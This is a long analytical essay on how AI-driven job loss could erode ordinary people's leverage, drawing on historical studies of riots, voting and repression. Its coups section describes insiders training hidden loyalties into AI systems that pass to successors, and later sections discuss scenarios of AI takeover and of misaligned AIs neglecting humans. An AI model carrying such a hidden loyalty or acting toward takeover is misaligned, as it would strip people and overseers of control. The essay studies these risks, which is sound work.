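Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax while they still have reasons to. The same argument applies to every scheme discussed here. A population that can still strike, pay taxes and fill the army can demand a constitutional right to income, which would be hard to take away later. If people wait until nobody needs their work, they will have to rely on goodwill. Anthropic also has a financial reason for starting early, because investments need time to grow.

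People can lose their rights after they lose the power that won them. In 1868 the Lakota and their allies, who had just forced the American army to abandon a line of forts, signed a treaty that guaranteed them the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877, after the army had defeated the Lakota, Congress took the land. The Supreme Court awarded compensation in 1980. Tribes in Washington State did better. The state had restricted their fishing for generations, but in 1974 a federal judge ruled that treaties from the 1850s entitled them to up to half of the salmon catch. The treaties survived, but they protected people only when someone powerful was willing to enforce them.

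Free Systems, written by a political scientist, objects to settling the terms of a social contract in advance. It argues that lasting social contracts are won by the people who need them, as when strikes and radical rivals pushed Franklin Roosevelt into the New Deal. It compares a bargain designed by AI companies to a settlement offer made before the other side has come to the table. It also expects the public to demand far more than a wealth fund and a shorter working week once many people lose their jobs.

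Alaska is a partial counterexample. Governor Jay Hammond designed the dividend although no mass movement had demanded it, and he hoped that recipients would defend the fund, which they did. But Hammond was an elected governor, not an oil company, and Alaskans could have voted him out.

Both arguments depend on people having leverage when they bargain, so they conflict less than they seem to. Free Systems predicts a serious backlash once unemployment rises by about two percentage points, when employers would still need most workers. People could win a settlement then if job losses build slowly, but the bargaining might begin too late if AI replaces most workers within a few years. The backlash might also be weaker than predicted. Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, points out that Americans did very little for the roughly 2 million people who lost jobs to Chinese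 competition, and he thinks 8 million displaced workers might be harder to help than 80 million.

Free Systems suggests a compromise in which AI companies commit now to share profits if measured unemployment reaches a certain level. This avoids paying for a disaster that may never happen. But the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose 7 million people in a labor force of 170 million are unemployed, and AI takes another 8 million jobs. Unemployment rises from 4.1% to 8.8% if everyone who loses a job keeps looking, but only to 4.3% if they all stop looking, and then the companies owe nothing. A better trigger would be the share of adults in work or the share of national income that goes to workers. Even then, a later government could repeal the commitment unless it was in a contract or a constitution.

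### Income without a say

Even if no government could cut it, an income of $60,000 a year would give a family no influence over whether AI companies cover nearby farmland with data centers or whether the army gives machines control of its weapons.

Owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily give people control over it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of its stock, because his shares carry extra votes. The American government agreed to vote its Intel shares with the company's board on most questions. Norway's sovereign wealth fund caps its holdings at 10% of any company, so it can rarely overrule anyone.

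Sanders's bill tries to give the public a say. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* explains that a seven-person commission would hold the fund's voting shares and could block decisions that were bad for the country. The commission would sometimes have to choose between protecting jobs and increasing the fund's income, because a company that replaced more workers might pay a larger dividend. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, so the public's control over AI would depend on its control over the president and the Senate.

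## Unrest, backlash and repression during mass job loss

People will still vote and staff the police and the army for some time after AI starts taking large numbers of jobs. In September 2026, Anthropic published three scenarios for the economy. In the most extreme one, according to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Millions of people would be angry and frightened, but the country would still depend on human work.

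Anger among people who lose their jobs to AI could lead to protests that win protection for workers or slow AI down. It could also bring an authoritarian leader to power, or the government could use AI to suppress protesters. These outcomes can overlap, since angry voters may elect the leader who suppresses the protests.

### Riots against threshing machines

The Swing riots of 1830, which may have helped bring about Britain's electoral reform, are also good evidence of how people react when machines replace their labor. Threshing, or separating grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. With a horse-driven machine, one worker could thresh five times as much as by hand.

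In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes and compared the results with records of unrest from 1830 to 1832. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without one.

Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying threshing machines, so a direct comparison of parishes could understate how much the machines provoked riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil therefore had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their laborers' mood, and they also had fewer riots. By this method, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the direct comparison.

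The larger number seems too high for a single machine, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one. If there were about nine machines for every one advertised, the effect of a single machine was closer to 0.7 riots, which is still large.

Riots broke out without mass unemployment. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong. Caprettini and Voth suggest that laborers there could leave for other work, though they consider this result tentative. If AI took office jobs everywhere at once, workers might have no other jobs to move to.

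The rioters had mixed success. They attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830, but the army put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. A 2017 draft of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards. The published version leaves out this finding, so the finding is weak evidence that the riots worked. The rioters' methods would also be hard to copy today, because a bookkeeper in Ohio may lose her job to software running in a data center in Texas.

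### Votes after factory closures

Unlike most English farm laborers, American workers who lost their jobs to Chinese competition could vote. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied how this affected American elections. It estimated each area's exposure from its initial mix of industries, and counted only import growth caused by changes in China, not by changes in American demand.

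They then compared a district more exposed than three quarters of the others with one less exposed than three quarters. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to Congress rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. By 2016, the chance of electing a *conservative* Republican had risen by 13.2 points more. In areas where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, liberal Democrats became more likely to win instead, mostly in place of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", and several of the estimates are only marginally significant.

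Republicans didn't win a larger share of the vote across the exposed districts, but they seem to have gained in close races, where a few points decide who wins. A minority hurt by AI could therefore change who governs, even if most voters were doing well.

It is less clear that these votes would produce welfare payments. Autor and his co-authors discuss a theory that economic losses can make people identify more with their nation or ethnic group and less with their class, so that they want more protection from foreigners and less redistribution. This theory gives a reason to doubt optimists who expect the unemployed to vote themselves a share of the wealth.

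The workers eventually got some protection in 2018, when President Trump imposed large tariffs on Chinese goods. *Help for the Heartland?* (2024), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck, found that the tariffs hadn't noticeably raised employment in the protected areas, but that voters there had moved towards Trump anyway. Politicians may learn that a visible response wins votes even if it doesn't bring back jobs.

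A conservative member of Congress is not a dictator, and these results are about polarization, not the end of democracy.

### Robots and the radical right

Industrial robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, examined 13 Western European countries from 1999 to 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have affected them, because robots may have pushed them out of a different one. So the researchers estimated which jobs someone with that person's characteristics would probably have held before robots spread, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how quickly the country was installing robots.

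More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after accounting for hostility to immigrants and other common explanations. In an earlier version of the research, Anelli and his co-authors also found that exposed people were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics, although they could still vote and many presumably still had jobs.

In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of unions may partly explain why the reaction to automation helped the right. If so, stronger unions might direct the same anger into demands for better pay and benefits. A backlash against AI also might not favor the right, because AI threatens different workers. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while language models are best at office work, much of which graduates do, and graduates have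 leaned towards the Democrats in recent American elections.

### Who turned to Hitler

The German economy shrank by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1932. The Nazis' share of eligible voters rose from less than 3% in December 1924 to 31.1% in July 1932. These figures alone do not show that the unemployed elected Hitler.

King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) found otherwise in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*. Because ballots were secret, the researchers estimated how different groups had voted from local election results and the makeup of each area's population. The unemployed, and workers likely to become unemployed, leaned towards the Communists and, to a lesser extent, the Social Democrats. The Nazis did especially well among people hurt by the depression but at little risk of unemployment, such as shopkeepers, self-employed professionals,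 servants, and people working in a family business.

Other researchers disagree. *Climate of Hate*, a study of the modern German far right, cites work linking unemployment to the Nazi vote, at least in 1932 and 1933. Both results could be true. In a town where half the factory workers had lost their jobs, shopkeepers lost customers, and the shopkeepers' votes might explain why the town voted Nazi.

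The unemployed may have hurt German democracy by supporting the Communists, even if few of them voted for Hitler. The Communists also wanted to replace the republic, and after the July 1932 election they and the Nazis together held more than half the seats in parliament, so the democratic parties could no longer form a majority.

The government's response to the depression made matters worse. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning cut spending and raised taxes, partly because he believed visible suffering would win foreign sympathy and help end Germany's First World War reparations. The economist Gregori Galofré-Vilà and his co-authors compared voting in about a thousand districts and a hundred cities across four elections from 1930 to 1933. The Nazis won a larger share of the vote where austerity was harsher, even after accounting for unemployment, wages and output. Their share was 2 to 5 percentage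 points higher where austerity was one standard deviation harsher, which is roughly a typical difference between places.

Duration seems to matter too. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* compared countries between the wars and found that far-right parties gained from long periods of economic trouble, not just from one or two bad years. Workers whom AI had permanently replaced could not wait for a recovery to bring their jobs back, as people can in a recession.

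### How much stability welfare could buy

These studies concern different kinds of loss.

| Study | What people faced | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| Caprettini and Voth | Loss of winter work | Riots |
| Autor and colleagues | Factory closures and decline in their area | Less support for moderates, more for conservatives and some liberals |
| Anelli and colleagues | Exposure to robots, whether or not they had lost a job | More support for the radical right |
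| King and colleagues | Unemployment, or a high risk of it | More support for Communists and Social Democrats |
| King and colleagues | Hardship with little risk of unemployment | More support for the Nazis |
| Galofré-Vilà and co-authors | Spending cuts and tax increases | More support for the Nazis |

The austerity study gives the best reason to think that welfare promotes stability. If cuts in support helped the Nazis, a government that kept up its spending through a wave of job losses could expect less extremism. Catholic areas of Germany may be another example. The Wilson Quarterly (2009), summarizing the work of King and his co-authors, attributes the weak Nazi vote there partly to the Church's welfare programs. But the Church also told its members not to vote for the Nazis, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

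Benefits for the unemployed would do less for people who feared losing their jobs or watched their town decline. A shopkeeper would gain indirectly, because her customers could keep buying. An accountant who expected AI to replace him next year would still be anxious and might resent paying to support people it had already replaced. Both would receive a basic income, but $12,000 a year wouldn't make up for losing a profession.

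There should at least be more wealth to share than in the 1930s. Colantone told Bocconi University that import competition led to the decline of whole industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to be growing, so governments could tax them to pay for redistribution.

### Why protest depends on soldiers refusing orders

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the mostly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Campaigns may stay peaceful where the government is already weak, which would explain some of the gap. But Chenoweth and Stephan argue convincingly that peaceful campaigns do well because they attract more people, and a large crowd is likely to include the friends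 and relatives of soldiers, police and officials.

In October 2000, hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Belgrade after Slobodan Milošević refused to accept that he had lost an election. Most of the police disobeyed orders to use force, and he resigned the next day.

A few refusals to obey orders are not enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and the government found other commanders. Bahrain's enormous protests in 2011 also failed. Many of the country's police were recruits from abroad with no relatives in the crowd, and Saudi Arabia and its allies sent troops to help the government. Armed machines would have even fewer ties to protesters than foreign recruits do.

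Automation also reduces the number of people who have to agree to repress a protest. If clearing a square takes 1,000 officers and each has a 10% chance of refusing, about 100 will refuse, and others who see them may refuse too. If ten people directing drones can do the same job, there is a 35% chance that nobody refuses. The government can also choose the ten for their loyalty.

Surveillance could stop a crowd from forming. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, plus many informants. The same ratio in the United States would require about 1.9 million staff, any of whom might warn a friend or leak a file. AI could let far fewer people monitor messages and cameras.

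There is some evidence from China that facial recognition helps governments suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three other economists found that local governments there bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology reduced later protests.

Protest was already becoming less effective before governments had today's AI. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements, such as smaller crowds and reliance on social media, which also makes organizers easier to track.

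The order in which AI replaces people is somewhat reassuring for now. AI can already do a lot of office work, but robots are much further from being able to police a city. So the first large group of people to lose their jobs would probably face human officers, although those officers might use AI to decide whom to arrest.

### How a few people could seize power

The same change would make coups easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, argues that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. Davidson, who doubted that gradual disempowerment would reach the people in charge, considers this kind of outcome more likely.

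"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a leader or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a system, which the government and the army might then adopt without knowing about it. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents' systems and persuade the public.

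Hidden loyalties are especially worrying because AI increasingly helps build its successors. A system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the next one, and a handful of people might eventually control systems throughout the government. Nobody has shown that such a loyalty would survive years of retraining and inspection.

Mass job loss could make a coup easier, though a coup doesn't require it. Riots would give a president a reason to claim emergency powers. A government short of revenue might replace officials with AI to save money, which would remove people who could have refused an illegal order. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, a revolt would be less likely to succeed, so those in power would have to concede less.

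The Forethought researchers think that AI could also provide a new check. Developers could train military and government systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outside experts inspect those systems for hidden loyalties, and divide control over them among several institutions. AI that reliably followed the law might be a better safeguard than human soldiers, since it would have no career or family for the regime to threaten. But whoever controlled its training could remove the safeguard from every copy at once, while a general has to win over an army one unit at a time.

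### American opinion and unions in late 2026

Americans are worried about AI, but few have lost a job to it, and unemployment is still around 4%. In August 2025, 71% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* cites Blue Rose Research polling, from May 2026 or earlier, in which AI still ranked low among the public's concerns, although it was rising faster than any other issue.

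The November exit poll that Lau and her colleagues cite suggests that AI mattered more to voters by then, but its question was different and its results don't separate concern about jobs from other complaints, such as data centers' effect on electricity bills. Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, notes that politicians have proposed many bans and other limits on data centers but few ways to give workers more say over AI.

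American unions have started to ask for that. On November 30, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The paper urges Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union, and notes that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI.

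The best-known example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The contract that ended it bars studios from using AI to write original material in place of people and from making writers use AI. The dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 also got a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports.

Most workers can't do the same. Only 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union, and Ramamurti cites Brookings Institution research showing that membership is especially low in the industries most exposed to AI. Programmers and human-resources staff would have to organize first, at a time when their employers might be looking for reasons to replace them. Ramamurti suggests councils of workers and employers that set rules for a whole industry, as California has for fast food. In Norway, unions have accepted automation in return for retraining or guaranteed wages.

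These agreements are a peaceful version of what the Swing rioters wanted, though they too depend on employers still needing the workers.

### Would job loss be a useful warning?

Some people who worry about AI think early job losses could do some good. Most voters will notice if their children can't find work, even though they will never read a paper about hidden loyalties in AI systems. If AI took a few million jobs while people still had most of their leverage, they might demand stronger controls on it before the more serious dangers arrived.

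The opposing view is that a government in an economic crisis would manage AI badly. It would collect less tax on wages and have more people to support, and its leaders would be busy with strikes and bankruptcies. They might also remove safety rules, hoping that faster AI development would bring growth. Another country's government might take advantage of the disorder.

The crisis could even come from AI falling short of investors' expectations. In These Times considers a crash in AI investment, perhaps one as bad as 2008, far more likely than AI transforming the economy as quickly as investors expect. In a crash, people would lose their jobs and there would be no new wealth to share. A crash might slow AI development and give governments more time to respond, but they would have less money to do so.

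The 1930s support both views. By 1933, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed, and the rate in Germany was at least as high. The United States introduced Social Security and a law protecting unions, while Germany became a dictatorship. The United States had much older democratic institutions, and Roosevelt increased government spending, whereas Chancellor Brüning had cut it in Germany. We can't tell from two countries which difference mattered more, but unemployment alone clearly didn't decide the outcome.

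A warning also has to come early enough, and people have to draw the right conclusion from it. Chinese imports surged after 2001, but the electoral gains for Republicans appeared only in 2010 and the large tariffs only in 2018. The tariffs did not bring back the lost jobs. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a response that takes 17 years will be far too late. Voters might also demand the wrong thing, such as a ban on AI in their own profession, while leaving the army free to automate.

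Job losses would be most useful as a warning if they were small and came early. If AI displaced a visible minority of educated workers over several years, they would have the skills and connections to make themselves heard, and the government could still afford to help them. A sudden loss of a fifth of all jobs would get everyone's attention but could also bring down the government that had to respond. Nobody can choose which of these happens, so it would be reckless to let unemployment rise in the hope that it serves as a warning.

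## Whether dependence would end in catastrophe

Once the protests and elections of the transition are over, most people might live on payments or dividends that they have no means of defending. Their lives would be insecure, but that insecurity wouldn't by itself kill anyone. The pessimists still have to explain why it would lead to permanent loss or death.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that are often confused. Extinction means that no humans are left. Irreversible collapse means that the survivors can never rebuild a working civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost their influence over civilization's future and every realistic way of regaining it, though they may be healthy and prosperous. Evidence for one outcome isn't evidence for the others. Even a worldwide economic collapse would leave people scattered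 across the planet with different ways of feeding themselves, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive.

### Four possible endings

The mildest outcome is comfortable dependence. People have homes, medicine and entertainment, but AI systems, or the few people who direct them, make the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

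Power could also end up with a few owners of AI companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho imagines governments so desperate for growth that they exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, until they can punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. The owners no longer need anyone else's work and retreat into self-sufficient "palace households." Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks a world of abundance and freedom is also possible.

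In the third ending, people die of neglect, although nobody decides to harm them. This is absolute disempowerment carried to its end.

The last possible catastrophe is extinction. Carvalho suggests that elites might see no reason for the masses to exist once machines can serve elites more efficiently. But the elites would also need a reason to kill people, such as wanting their land or fearing a revolt. Even if they killed everyone else, they would survive themselves, so literal extinction would probably require AI that nobody controlled or a weapon that also killed its owners.

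### Outbid for land and energy

People can starve in a growing economy. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen estimated that Bengal had only about 5% less food that year than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Military spending had created a boom in Calcutta. City workers could pay more for rice, and rural laborers, whose wages hadn't kept up, could not. Some of them died outside well-stocked shops that the police protected. (Other historians think the harvest was worse than Sen believed.)

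In a machine economy, the richer bidders for land would be AI companies or the AI systems acting for them. Solar developers already often pay American farmers several times what a field would rent for as cropland. If enough land went to computers and power plants, food prices would rise until growing food paid just as well. People with plenty of money would still eat, but someone who lived on $12,000 a year and spent $3,000 of it on food could not survive a fivefold rise in food prices.

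Owning land is the best protection against this, because nobody can outbid a family for land it refuses to sell. The family could rent half of its farm to a data center and live well on the rent. Scarcity makes landowners richer, so the danger is mostly to people who own little.

However, a title to land protects its owner only as far as the government upholds it. In 2005 the US Supreme Court let the city of New London, Connecticut, take Susette Kelo's house for a private development that the city expected to bring in jobs and taxes. The site stayed empty for years afterwards, and the public was so angry about the ruling that more than 40 states restricted such takings. Voters won those restrictions while politicians still needed their support. A government could also force people off their land through taxes, without touching their titles. If data center developers bid up the plot under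 a house from $100,000 to $10 million, a 1% land tax would rise from $1,000 to $100,000 a year. The family could sell and be rich, but it would have to find another home in the same market.

Comparative advantage wouldn't prevent any of this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, points out that the principle compares trading with not trading, rather than with taking. He observes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that Europeans could not always do better by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

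The historian Patrick Wolfe, whom Carvalho cites, argued that settlers who wanted land drove out or killed the people living on it, whereas colonizers who wanted labor had a reason to keep the local people alive. This supports the pessimists, but the difference between the two kinds of colony was not always so clear. Disease killed enormous numbers of people in both, and Spanish colonists in the Caribbean worked the Taíno to death even though they needed Taíno labor.

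### How far a little goodwill would go

A rich enough civilization could keep everyone alive with a tiny fraction of its resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of the electricity the world generates today. Growing their food takes far more energy, because crops capture only about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they could leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth and lose less than half a billionth of the Sun's output.

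Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and keeping people alive without preserving Earth would take even less. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might therefore boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter.

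Yudkowsky isn't reassured by how small the fraction is. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 unless he wants to, even though he can afford it.

This argument is good when applied to AI that doesn't care about people at all, but weaker when applied to human owners, because nearly everyone cares a little about others. One owner willing to support everyone might be enough. If there were 1,000 owners, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing, the chance that none would be is about 1 in 23,000. Their attitudes wouldn't be independent, since a small elite could come to share the view that everyone else is a burden, but it would still be surprising if none of them cared.

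However, someone who cares slightly about keeping people alive may still spend nothing on it. Suppose an owner gets one unit of satisfaction from each dollar she spends on keeping people alive and two from each dollar she spends on exploring space. If exploration never becomes less rewarding, she will spend every dollar on it. Most people would find the tenth spaceship less exciting than the first, but an AI might value each one equally.

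The tiny fractions also apply to a civilization that has spread far beyond Earth. Until then, supporting people would take a larger share of output. Paying everyone in the world $12,000 a year would take most of today's output, about 8% of an economy ten times as large, and 0.08% of one a thousand times as large. Land is a harder problem, because farming uses almost half of the world's habitable land, and that share wouldn't shrink just because machines made everything else abundant. The most dangerous period may therefore be when the machine economy is already huge but still confined to Earth.

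Competition could make it harder for AIs to be generous to humans during that period. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers a case in which several AIs are in an industrial race and can't agree to hold back. If keeping humans alive takes a substantial fraction of an AI's resources, any AI that does so will fall behind the others.

The owners' goodwill must also last, and people would have no way to force them to keep paying. If there is a 1% chance each year that the goodwill ends for good, people have only a 37% chance of still being supported after a century. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years. But generous owners could build AI systems that keep paying people even if later owners want to stop, which no benefactor could do in the past.

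The decline of horses is a partial precedent. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. It has more than 6 million horses today, mainly because people enjoy them, but that is still far below the 1915 level. Humans start with an advantage over horses because they can vote and own property.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks people would probably fight back rather than passively die as a side effect of rapid industrial growth. He expects an AI takeover to end in either relatively few deaths or extinction. This is a strong objection to scenarios of sudden neglect, but a weaker one to scenarios of slow decline. Hungry people in Bengal mostly didn't storm the shops, and people in a slow decline might never see a good moment to fight.

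### Is unemployment the cause or a symptom?

Grace thinks job loss is just the part of the trouble that people find easiest to see, rather than its start. In her account, companies build AI that is better than humans at everything, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. Such agents would beat people at investing and politics as well as at work. She says that asking people whether they are more afraid of unemployment or extinction is like asking drivers whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid flying through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

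The comparison works if the AI has its own goals. If AI reliably obeys its owners, people can still lose their jobs and political influence to other people, but extinction becomes much less likely, so unemployment and extinction are separate problems again.

A LessWrong writer argues that technological unemployment is the main concern about AI because people would be in danger once they were no longer useful. In the writer's view, society looks after people because they produce things, and an AI that still needed humans would trade with them, or at worst enslave them, instead of killing them. A critic replied that the real danger is conflict over resources, and compared an AI that wants what people own and is strong enough to take it to an invading army rather than a cheaper worker.

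The weaker side's usefulness gives the stronger side a reason not to fight, but that reason is sometimes not enough to prevent war. Britain was Germany's best export customer in 1913, and the two countries were at war a year later.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating having a job as the same thing as being hard to replace. Workers can keep their jobs and still lose most of their leverage if machines could replace them as soon as they went on strike. Losing their jobs weakens them further, because they also lose the savings, unions and skills that could help them resist. So unemployment contributes to people's loss of power, but AI's ability to replace them matters more.

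A sudden AI takeover would not require any job losses. Sienicki and Sienicki consider what an AI system might need to cause a disaster on its own: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, the ability to keep operating, and skill at strategy. A system could have all of these inside a laboratory before any company had used it to replace a worker. On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky warns against assuming that the same work will be easy or hard for AI as for people. If it isn't, large job losses may not come before a takeover.

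These views have different implications for policy.

| What drives the loss of power | What would help most | What protecting jobs would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss itself | Shared ownership, constitutional rights to income, stronger unions | It would preserve leverage while AI can't easily step in |
| AI that can outdo people at everything | AI that wants what people want, and limits on what it may own or decide | It would buy some time |
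| A sudden takeover | Testing, security and restrictions on the most capable systems | Almost nothing |

Some measures help whichever view is right, so a government that is unsure could start with those. For example, keeping humans in the police and the army preserves people's leverage over their rulers and denies weapons to an AI that might turn on everyone.

### How likely is the whole slide?

The feared path to catastrophe has five steps: work loses value, income comes to depend on politics, people lose leverage, those in power stop serving them, and the loss becomes permanent. If each step has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% per step, it is about 59%. Two people can therefore agree that each step is likely but disagree widely about whether all five will happen.

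The probability given to each step must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. Someone might see a 20% chance that rulers will stop serving their people, mainly because rulers will probably still need them, but a 70% chance if rulers no longer need them. The 70% figure is the right one to multiply, because the 20% figure already includes the chance that the earlier steps don't happen. Using 20% would count that chance twice and make the whole sequence look less likely than it is.

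A common cause also means the links tend to hold or fail together. Suppose AI is equally likely to become able to do nearly everything or to stall at office work. In the first case, each link has a 95% chance of holding, and in the second, 45%. Each link then has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is about 40%, compared with 17% if the links were independent.

| Links that hold | Links unrelated, 70% each | Links with a common cause, 70% each on average |
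|---|---|---|
| The first | 70% | 70% |
| The first two | 49% | 55% |
| The first three | 34% | 47% |
| The first four | 24% | 43% |
| All five | 17% | 40% |

The difference arises because each link that holds is evidence that AI has become very capable, which makes the next link more likely to hold. Once four links have held, the chance that the fifth will hold has risen from 70% to about 93%, and treating the links as independent would badly understate the danger. The inputs are invented, so the table illustrates how to reason about the slide but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

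If the links are independent, the most likely outcome, with a 53% chance, is that the slide starts but stops before the end. If it stops after three links, people depend on the goodwill of rulers who don't need them. Nothing terrible has happened to them at that point, but they aren't safe.

The calculation also leaves out disasters that don't follow the chain. Sienicki and Sienicki split the total risk into existential outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as gradual disempowerment. The total should also include the chance of a sudden takeover.

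### Where people could still turn back

The early links are reversible. If wages collapse, a government can slow automation or share out ownership, and voters can replace a government that refuses. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a technology to an open door, which people can choose not to walk through. The comparison fits the first two links.

The loss of human power becomes much harder to reverse once a government no longer needs people to carry out its orders. After that, people can regain power only if whoever controls the machines gives it back or loses control of them.

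Lost skills could also make it harder to turn back. Carvalho thinks competition with AI may lead people to spend less effort on learning and leave them with fewer successful people to learn from. On a small scale, the American nuclear program lost the ability to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank after most of the staff who knew the process had left. It took years to work out how to make it again, even with trained engineers and a reason to hurry. A population that had not run its own power stations for two generations would have a harder time relearning how.

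A long loss of power isn't necessarily permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that calling a loss permanent requires evidence beyond the fact that people haven't recovered yet. Russian serfdom lasted for centuries before Tsar Alexander II ended it in 1861. But he did so after defeat in the Crimean War had shown that Russia needed a more modern army and economy, and rulers with capable machines might never have such a reason to free people.

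Differences between countries give some reason for hope. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems. People who want change could then look to a country that is doing better, as East Germans in 1989 could see a freer and richer country next door. Humanity's loss of power could be permanent only if it happened in every country or if one machine-run power dominated the rest.

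### Would comfortable dependence be a catastrophe?

Many researchers would say that dependence would end in catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines existential risks as threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential. It calls a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population catastrophic, but not existential if people can eventually recover. By these definitions, a plague that killed a billion people could rank below a world where everyone is well fed but nobody can change anything, if humanity later recovered from the plague, though many people would reject that ranking.

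People who doubt that dependence would end in catastrophe could point out that most people have almost no influence over civilization now. One vote hardly ever decides an election, and few people expect to affect what their country builds or whom it fights. Retired people depend on others for their income, and many enjoy retirement. Roughly 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and a secure income would greatly improve their lives, whoever ran the world.

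The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that dependence is objectionable even when it is pleasant. A slave with a kind master may live well, he says, but is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. People living on the goodwill of AI owners would be in much the same position. The objection is weaker if their support is secure, but it is hard to see how people with no power could make it secure.

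People might also have to give up some of the independence that adults now have. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* suggests that the law may need to shield human minds from some kinds of interference by AI, and compares the result to an economy of children aged ten and under. Children can be very happy under such protection, but they expect to outgrow it.

Another loss would be the ability to correct mistakes. People once accepted slavery and denied women the vote. They changed both, but they may be doing things today that their descendants will find just as shocking. If people lose their influence permanently, they won't be able to correct the machine economy's mistakes, including any harm to animals or to AI systems that can suffer. A person could be content in such a world and still be right to regret this loss.

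Grey and Segerie describe a more personal danger, which they call "ikigai risk" after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. People could be safe and comfortable but feel that nothing they do matters, because AI does all of it better. This may be less of a problem than it sounds. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and most parents keep raising their children even if someone else would be better at it.

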